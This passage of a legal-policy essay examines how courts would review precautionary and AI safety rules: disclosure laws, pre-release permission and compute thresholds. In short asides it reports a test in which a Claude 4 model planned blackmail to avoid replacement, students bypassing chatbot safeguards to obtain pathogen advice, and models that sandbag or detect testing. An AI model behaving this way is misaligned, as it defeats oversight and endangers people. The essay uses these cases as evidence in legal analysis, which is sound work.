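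In a February 2021 case, the Czech Constitutional Court reviewed a government ban on most retail sales and services, with 36 exceptions. The court accepted that fewer contacts would slow the virus, and it did not expect a perfect solution while experts disagreed. But it repeatedly asked for the sources behind this particular list of exceptions and received none that explained it. American studies of restaurants, gyms and cafés did not show why shops had to close. The court thought the government had had time to do better after a year of the pandemic.

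South Africa's tobacco ban would probably fail this review too, because the minister had no data on whether quitting for a few months helped. The virginiamycin ban might also fail, because the Council had no valid expert opinion on the study of live rats and a demanding court could have required one. Under Friedman and Sangiuliano's approach, though, the virginiamycin ban would probably survive.

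The obvious weakness of this approach is that a careful process can produce a bad rule. Suppose the South African minister had commissioned an honest report, which found that quitting smoking might help but that nobody knew whether it would, and had then considered a tax and promised monthly reviews. Her procedure would have been good, but by the challengers' estimate the ban might still have kept only about 16 patients out of intensive care. Vyhnánek and colleagues would let judges intervene when a measure is plainly disproportionate and there is little evidence that milder ones would fail. That exception seems necessary, but it requires some of the substantive judgment that their method is meant to avoid.

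A court can also strike down a good rule because of poor procedure. Austria's court rejected the mask requirement in schools because the minister had not documented the reasons for it. The court did not decide whether children needed masks. The government could presumably reissue the rule with a proper explanation, but during an epidemic people might die because of the delay.

How strictly courts review a rule depends on the judges. Vyhnánek and colleagues admit that review can range from "almost anything goes" to demanding. They want governments to justify emergency measures as rigorously as practically possible, and suggest that judges might need training in empirical methods to check whether governments have done so.

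### Counting doubt in the government's favour

Ondřejek and Horák (2024), in *Proportionality during Times of Crisis*, argue for changing the proportionality test itself in emergencies. Doubt about whether a rule is suitable, necessary or proportionate would then count against the challenger instead of the government, and courts would strike down a rule only if it is "manifestly" unsuitable, unnecessary or disproportionate on the available data. Review would become stricter as scientists learn more, because challengers could more easily prove that a rule fails this test.

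In 2020, a Bavarian court rejected a ban on barbecues in public places because it covered gatherings of any size, when only large crowds were a problem. Ondřejek and Horák would have upheld the ban early in the pandemic unless it was very likely that a milder rule, such as keeping people three metres apart, would work as well. They prefer this test to American rationality review, which omits the balancing step and could therefore allow measures as harsh as China's strictest lockdowns.

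Under their test, the tobacco ban would probably pass the suitability step, since even 16 fewer patients is a contribution. The challengers would then have to show that a temporary tax was very likely to work as well, which would be difficult if smugglers could undercut the taxed price. The ban might still fail at the balancing stage, because it burdens 8 million smokers for the sake of so few patients, but it has a much better chance under this test than under semiprocedural review.

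The virginiamycin ban could do worse under Ondřejek and Horák's test, even though the test is built on precaution. They define an emergency as an existing or impending disaster with unusually high uncertainty and unusually serious possible consequences. The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk, so a court might apply the ordinary test and count every doubt against the Council. Because Ondřejek and Horák treat emergency as a matter of degree, a court could still give the Council some benefit of the doubt. Even so, their proposal helps a government most once a disaster is visible, and less when the danger is slow or has never happened.

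Ondřejek and Horák also argue that the less people know about a disaster, the worse the consequences they should expect if the government does nothing. This is the weakest part of the argument, because ignorance widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions, and a court that treated it as a sign of danger would reward governments for not investigating. They also don't specify exactly what each side would have to prove.

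### Comparing worst cases

Sunstein calls strong precaution paralysing and offers a narrower rule in *Laws of Fear* (2005). His anti-catastrophe principle applies when people can name a catastrophic outcome but cannot assign it a probability. The regulator then leans towards the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a method decision theorists call maximin. The regulator must also consider what the precautions cost and what dangers they create. Sunstein designed the principle mainly for regulators, but a court could use it to judge whether a regulator's choice was reasonable.

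Choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome suits the virginiamycin ban well. The worst outcome without the ban was that resistance would spread and doctors would lose a family of drugs for dangerous infections. The worst outcome with the ban was that farmers and one manufacturer would lose money, which was clearly less bad. Nobody could estimate the probability that resistance would spread and doctors would lose the drugs.

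The principle gives the tobacco ban little support. In the worst case officials feared, the ban would have made up only a few per cent of the shortage of intensive care beds, so hospitals would have been overwhelmed with or without it. Here the principle has an advantage over Friedman and Sangiuliano's scale, because applying it means comparing what happens with and without the rule.

The weakness of Sunstein's principle is that someone can imagine a terrible outcome for almost anything. Judge Warren used similar reasoning when he stopped publication of the hydrogen bomb article. The woman who feared the particle collider could have used it too, unless the court first excluded dangers without a credible mechanism, as the German judges did. Excluding such dangers requires a rough judgment of likelihood, so the principle shares this difficulty with the stronger versions of precaution.

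## What an AI safety rule would need to survive review

To reduce catastrophic AI risk, a government could require developers to publish their safety plans, require them to get permission before releasing a model, or ban the largest models. The American state laws on this risk require publication. The stricter options limit more rights, and a court would probably want better evidence for them. Based on the earlier cases, the table shows which rights companies would probably rely on and which test each legal system would probably apply.

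| Rule | United States | Canada | Germany | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and report incidents | Speech: a test for compelled disclosure, from lenient to strict | Expression: Oakes | Occupation, trade secrets: proportionality | Business, trade secrets: manifest error |
| Get permission before release | If a model is speech, probably intermediate scrutiny plus safeguards for licensing; if not, rationality review | Expression, if releasing a model conveys meaning: Oakes | Occupation, property, research: proportionality | Business, property, research: manifest error |
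| No training or publishing above a threshold | Training: probably rationality review. Publishing research: the presumption against prior restraint | Expression for publishing; perhaps no Charter right to train | As above, with a heavier burden to justify | As above, with a heavier burden to justify |

Canada's Charter does not protect property or business freedom as such, so a company that only wanted to train a model might have no Charter claim. Germany's constitution protects research more strongly than business, and parliament may limit research only to protect other constitutional values, such as life and health. A German rule would also have to be compatible with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

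### Publishing plans and reporting incidents

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. These companies must publish and follow a framework for testing for catastrophic risk and reducing it, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law sets no safety standard. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

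SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

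New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses much the same definitions. The main differences, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), are that companies have 72 hours to report most incidents, fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and a state agency can write further rules. In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

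Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and became the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

All these laws compel speech, so an American court would have to choose among the tests at issue in *xAI v. Bonta*. Risk assessments call for opinions, so they would be harder to defend than safety frameworks. SB 53 reduces the problem by letting each company choose its methods and redact trade secrets, and by protecting it from liability for reasonable statements made in good faith.

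The benefit of publication is harder to show. A published plan makes a model safer only if someone uses it to make the company behave better. California's expert working group, which the governor set up in 2024, compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about cancer. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did. That suggests the bill would impose little burden but also bring little benefit. When the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed California's video game law, it counted against the law that most shops already followed the age ratings. Anthropic's answer was that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety work and disclosures.

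On balance, the publication duty is the easiest of these rules to defend. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Courts may also never rule on the merits of the state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal in Congress that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but bar states from enforcing laws on model development for three years.

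### Permission before release

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter rule, SB 1047, which would have made developers test large models before release and banned them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines an even stricter approach, a licensing system like those for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, in which a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it.

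If releasing a model counts as speech, a licence requirement is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, such as the order against the hydrogen bomb article, from an "administrative" one, a licensing scheme with procedural safeguards. They expect courts to allow the administrative kind. The safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. The court said that a censor must decide within a short fixed time and, to block a film, must go to court and prove its case. Later cases relaxed these requirements where a permit does not depend on content.

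A licensing agency would also need clear authority from Congress, or its rule could fail as the workplace vaccination rule did. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress could partly solve this by writing the main standards into the statute and leaving the agency to update the tests.

How officials apply a safety rule can also affect whether it survives review. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) argues that SB 1047 would have survived intermediate scrutiny, but that a rule might not if officials rejected every safety certificate without reading it or set a standard they knew no model could meet. A standard that no model can meet yet is a harder case. The article accepts that a developer might have to shelve a model because nobody knows how to stop users from getting round its safeguards.

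European judges might find a permission rule more familiar. Germany already required safety approval before anyone could sow genetically modified crops, and its Constitutional Court accepted further burdens. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks. To require permission as well, the EU would have to explain what it adds to these duties and compare the consequences of requiring it with those of not requiring it.

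### A ban above a threshold

Suppose a legislature bans training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, publishing the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶, and publishing research on how to build such a model. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An American court would treat the three parts of this ban differently.

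Training mostly means running computers, so a limit on it looks like a rule about conduct. The legality of the limit on publishing weights depends on the unsettled question of whether weights are speech. The limit on research would be the hardest to defend. Mark and Scher regard it as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Judge Warren found such a threat in the hydrogen bomb case, but his ruling is weak authority.

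In Germany and the EU, the ban would be much more restrictive than the modified-crop rules, which never stopped anyone from growing an approved crop. It could also stop the research that might show whether large models are dangerous. Bickenbach raised the same objection to the gene technology act. An exemption for safety research in supervised facilities would partly address that objection, but the government would then have to explain why supervised training is safe enough.

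### Whether a model is speech

Lawyers who argue that the First Amendment protects AI have mostly claimed that model weights resemble computer code, which some courts have treated as speech, and that limiting what a model may produce also limits what it may "say". TechFreedom, a technology policy group, takes this side. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that a model's answers do not express the views of any person with speech rights.

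The argument against protecting weights as speech is fairly strong. As Lawfare points out, no person writes them, and even experts can barely read them. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* did not treat as speech. They think courts would probably protect training algorithms, at least in academic work, because people write them in ordinary programming languages and discuss them with colleagues. A ban that covered both would therefore be easier to challenge in court than one limited to weights.

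The First Amendment only partly protects even readable code. Federal appeals courts held in 2000 and 2001 that a program can both express ideas and perform functions, and that the government has more latitude to regulate the functions. A critic can answer that a language model's function is to produce language, so its function and its expression are hard to separate.

Whether a model's outputs are protected as speech depends largely on whose rights are at stake. Mark and Scher doubt that a court would give speech rights to a model itself. Corporations have these rights because they are groups of people, and a model is not. But a person who uses a model to write a pamphlet is still speaking, and readers have rights too. In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign propaganda, although the foreigners who wrote it had no obvious claim of their own. Lawfare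 accepts part of this argument, agreeing that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional, but it regards models as tools for expression, which deserve weaker protection than speech itself.

The article compares safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires, an example the U.S. Supreme Court later used in *Chiles v. Salazar*. The comparison fits some AI risks better than others. A rule against models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own resembles a fire ban because it concerns what a model does. A rule against models that explain how to make a pathogen depends on what the answer says, so a challenger could ask for strict scrutiny. The government would have to rely on cases like *Holder*, where the court let Congress forbid even peaceful advice to terrorist groups, or on the exception for speech that is part of a crime. A legislature could put the rules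 on autonomous action and on dangerous information in separate sections, so that a court could strike down one and keep the other.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment*, published in a University of Pennsylvania law journal, Kogan (2025) argues that AI outputs are protected speech in many important cases and that the risk of human extinction is too speculative to override this protection. His argument is reasonable for rules justified only by the risk of extinction, since nobody has observed anything close to it. But a government does not need to prove a risk of extinction to justify a rule against smaller catastrophes. The threshold in SB 53 is 50 deaths or injuries, and evidence for a harm of that size is much easier to get. Kogan's argument is stronger against a sweeping ban, whose supporters may need to cite the largest harms to justify it.

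### What each kind of evidence proves

Legislators who want an AI safety rule tend to cite many worrying findings together. A court would have to ask which findings show that a danger exists, which show how large it is, and which show whether the rule would reduce it.

| Evidence | Danger | Size | Benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | What a model can do in a test | Little | Only if testers repeat them with the required safeguards |
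| Trials of misuse assistance | How much more people can do with a model than without | Little | Only if one group uses a model with the required safeguards |
| Recorded incidents | Harms that have already happened | Says little about events much worse than any so far | Only if someone compares cases with and without the rule |
| Expert forecasts | Estimates of likelihood | Estimates of deaths or damage | Only if forecasters also estimate the rule's effect |

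*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a 2022 test in which researchers altered a drug-design AI to reward toxicity. Within six hours, it had produced 40,000 potential chemical weapons. The test is good evidence that AI can suggest dangerous molecules, but not that someone could make and release them. It is also poor evidence for a law like SB 53, because a specialised drug-design system needs far fewer operations than the law's threshold of 10²⁶. Newsom warned in his veto message for SB 1047 that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones.

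Tests for loss of control have a different weakness, which is that they can rely on situations built to provoke the behaviour. In one such test, researchers told a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model responded with a plan to blackmail the engineer. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but a government would still have to explain why something similar might happen in normal use and how it could lead to mass casualties.

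For misuse, the background paper describes a classroom exercise at MIT. Students without special training used chatbots for an hour, bypassed the safeguards, and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on making them. But the exercise had no comparison group limited to a search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbots added. California's working group centred its advice on this question of "marginal risk".

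A better trial could measure the danger and the rule's benefit together. Suppose that 4% of volunteers complete a difficult but harmless laboratory task with only a search engine, 10% with an unrestricted model, and 5% with a model that has the safeguards the rule requires. The safeguards then remove

*(10 − 5) ÷ (10 − 4) ≈ 0.83*

or 83% of the help the model gave. But if half of the people who wanted to misuse it could switch to an equally capable model that the rule does not reach, the reduction falls to about 42%. The trial would need hundreds of volunteers in each group, because chance alone could easily produce such small differences among a few dozen. It would also test only one step on the way to a weapon.

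Recorded incidents could eventually be the most persuasive evidence, and SB 53 was partly meant to collect it. California's emergency office must send legislators its first yearly summary by 1 January 2027. But late amendments narrowed what companies have to report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzes the July version, which counted any theft of a model's weights as a critical incident. The final law counts a theft only if someone dies or suffers physical injury. The narrower definition lowers the burden on companies, but a legislature that later wants a stricter rule will know less about near misses.

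Of these sources, only forecasts estimate the likelihood of an event with no precedent. In 2023, hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It shows that many informed people take the danger seriously, but it gives no probability. Legislators would learn more by asking forecasters separately about the chance of a disaster, the number of deaths and the effect of the proposed rule, and by publishing how accurate those forecasters have been in the past. Legislators should also ask who employs the forecasters, since a developer may have reasons to exaggerate its models' power or to play down their risks.

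Most of these examples date from 2025 or earlier. A legislature that acts in late 2026 should have results from the models it plans to regulate, especially since the background paper called the risks of advanced models "speculative and remote" in May 2025. A company's lawyers would quote that phrase, even though the paper also said the risks might be catastrophic.

### What the legislature should put on record

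California's record for SB 53 is a reasonable model. The committee explained how each type of harm could occur and why advanced models might add to the danger from older technology. It recorded that legislators had considered a stricter bill, the governor had vetoed it, and an expert group had then studied the subject. It also printed industry's objections at length. The House report on TikTok contained a similar history of failed alternatives, which helped the federal government in court. New York's legislature put some of its reasoning into the law itself. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that reports let the government watch for new capabilities that may threaten the public.

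But the California analysis does not discuss free speech, although publication duties plainly raise it. It gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or how far the law would reduce the risk. This may be enough for a disclosure law under a lenient test. For a permission rule or a ban, the record should also contain:

- the causal path to the disaster, with the evidence for each link and the experts who dispute it;
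- ranges for the probability and the number of deaths, with a note of which inputs are measurements and which are cautious assumptions;
- tests of how well the required safeguards work, including how easily people could turn to another model;
- the milder rules that legislators considered, and what each would fail to prevent;
- the burden on speech, research and smaller companies;
- the findings that would lead the legislature to loosen or repeal the rule.

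The differences among the state laws may not provide the missing comparison that would show what audits add. Illinois will require audits and California does not, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) predicts that the state laws will work as a single national standard, because the same companies operate everywhere. That may leave no large developer without audits to compare with. Researchers could compare the companies' conduct before and after 2028, though other things will change in the meantime.

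### A model a court could follow

Suppose that a government fears an epidemic that would kill one million people, started by someone with help from an AI model. A simple causal path has three links. In a given year, there is a one in ten chance that a group seriously tries, a one in ten chance that it succeeds in making the pathogen with the model's help, and a one in ten chance that the release grows into an epidemic of that size. The yearly probability is

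*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001*

or 0.1%. None of these figures is certain, so the government gives a range from 0.01% to 1%. It proposes a permission rule, which it expects to lower the chance of success in making the pathogen from 10% to 8%, a cut of one fifth. A milder rule that requires testing but no permission would lower it to 8.5%, a cut of 15%.

| | Probability 0.01% a year | Probability 1% a year |
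|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without a rule | 100 | 10,000 |
| Lives the permission rule saves | 20 | 2,000 |
| Lives the milder rule saves | 15 | 1,500 |
| Extra lives from requiring permission | 5 | 500 |

A government would naturally tell the court that its rule saves 20 to 2,000 lives a year. That figure shows whether the rule helps, but the last row matters for necessity because it shows what the government gains by choosing the stricter rule. Courts would interpret these figures differently depending on the legal test.

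| Test | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Rationality review | Saving even 20 lives a year is a sensible reason for the rule, and the milder rule is irrelevant |
| EU review for manifest error | The wide range is acceptable if science supports the causal path and the authority compared acting with not acting |
| German proportionality | The milder rule saves fewer lives, so permission is necessary; balancing then weighs 5 to 500 lives against the added burden |
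| Oakes | The government gets some leeway on necessity, but should say how much risk it is willing to accept |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The government may choose the stricter rule unless it burdens substantially more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | The state must prove that the extra benefit is real and that a rule with three quarters of the effect is not enough |

The extra benefit is also the least certain figure in the model. Suppose the permission rule could cut the risk by 10% to 30%, and the milder rule by 5% to 25%. If these errors are independent, the permission rule could cut the risk by as much as 25 percentage points more than the milder rule, or as much as 15 points less. With a yearly probability of 0.1%, that ranges from 250 more lives saved to 150 fewer. The state would probably lose under strict scrutiny with such figures.

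The government can narrow this gap without knowing the probability of an epidemic. If the permission rule includes all the tests in the milder rule, it is unlikely to do worse unless its delays hold back useful safety work. The remaining question is whether officials would stop dangerous models that developers would have released after the same tests. The government could count how often a company has released a model despite a bad test result. If it finds no such cases, it has little reason to require permission.

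Judges should scrutinize the top of the range most closely, because cautious overestimates multiply. If an analyst, to be cautious, overestimates the probability of each of the three links by a factor of three, the final probability is 27 times too high. If each link had its own figure, a challenger could contest the weakest one, and a court could see whether the rule would still survive review with that figure corrected.

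### Thresholds, exemptions, appeals and expiry

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, because a developer can tell before training whether it will cross the line. But it measures danger only roughly. The EU's starting point of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of California's, although the AI Act also lets regulators consider other signs of risk, and a scientific panel can alert them to models below the line. The threshold also ages. If developers need half as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take

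*10²⁶ ÷ 2³ ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁵*

in three years, and would escape a California-style rule. SB 53 asks a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, though only the legislature can adopt them.

Revenue thresholds are harder to defend. Business groups told the committee that small companies can build risky models too, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the state's own working group advised against generic thresholds of this kind. A challenger could attack the exemption for small companies, much as courts faulted the video game law for leaving cartoons alone. California can answer that SB 53 still requires smaller developers of very large models to report incidents, and that the full duties would cost them more relative to their income. That is a fair reason to excuse them from paperwork, but a poor one for letting them release a model that a large company could not.

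A better permission rule would use computing power only to determine who has to test, then use the test results to determine which models need permission. Harmless large models would not need it. The German curfew worked similarly, with restrictions that switched on and off according to a public measurement. The government would still have to check that developers do not make their models perform badly in tests to avoid the rule.

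Some exemptions make the rule fit the danger more closely. SB 53 leaves out risks from information already available in much the same form without a model, since suppressing it would do little good. Under the July version of the bill, sharing a model mainly for evaluation did not count as deployment, and a permission rule should keep such an exemption so that outside researchers can look for dangers. Any exemption for government contractors or favoured industries would need evidence that their use is less risky, or challengers will cite it as a comparable risk that the rule leaves unregulated.

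Developers also need to know what they have to do. When Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A permission rule should name the tests, the results that count as failure and the date by which the agency must decide. If the agency refuses permission, it should give reasons and disclose its evidence, with a judge keeping dangerous details confidential. The appeal has to be fast, because a short restriction like the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models can end long before an ordinary lawsuit does.

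Penalties should also be proportionate to the danger. Business groups objected that SB 53 could impose a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error, and they asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. Such a grace period seems reasonable for a late or incomplete document, but not for failing to report the theft of a dangerous model.

Finally, a permission rule or a ban should expire after perhaps two years unless the legislature renews it, and an independent review should take place some months before the deadline. The review would repeat the safeguard tests on current models and compare the government's forecasts with what happened. Letting a ban on publishing weights expire would do less harm if the models it covers have become ordinary by then. If they are still dangerous, the government will have had two years to collect the evidence for renewal.

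### Whether the evidence would come too late

One objection is that governments may not get this evidence before a catastrophe. Mark and Scher note that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 midair collision, and argue that waiting for an equivalent disaster with advanced AI could be fatal because recovery might be impossible. The committee's July analysis quotes a similar warning from the International AI Safety Report.

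Much of the necessary evidence can be gathered before a catastrophe. Researchers can test whether safeguards stop misuse, measure how much a model helps a novice and check whether developers ignore bad results. Courts in the EU, Germany and Canada have upheld rules on less evidence than that. The government would still not know the probability of disaster, but an EU court upheld the virginiamycin ban without such a figure.

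A legislature can also start with the milder rule and collect evidence while it is in force. In the worked example, two years with no rule would lead to 40 to 4,000 more expected deaths than two years under the permission rule, while the milder rule would lead to 10 to 1,000 more. Those are still serious losses, but the milder rule keeps three quarters of the protection and would give the government the test results it needs to defend a stricter rule.

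This approach fails if the danger grows quickly or if one release is enough to cause lasting harm. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. A government with specific evidence about such a model would have good reason to block its release for a few months while it finished testing the model, and the short duration would help in court. The hardest case is a model that behaves well in every test because it can detect that it is being tested. The government's only evidence might then be a plausible mechanism and some laboratory examples of deception. A German court might uphold a temporary limit on that evidence if scientists took the mechanism seriously. An American court applying strict scrutiny probably would not. A legislature worried about this danger therefore has a strong reason to regulate training and security practices before it tries to restrict publication,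 because rules on those practices are easier to defend as regulation of conduct.
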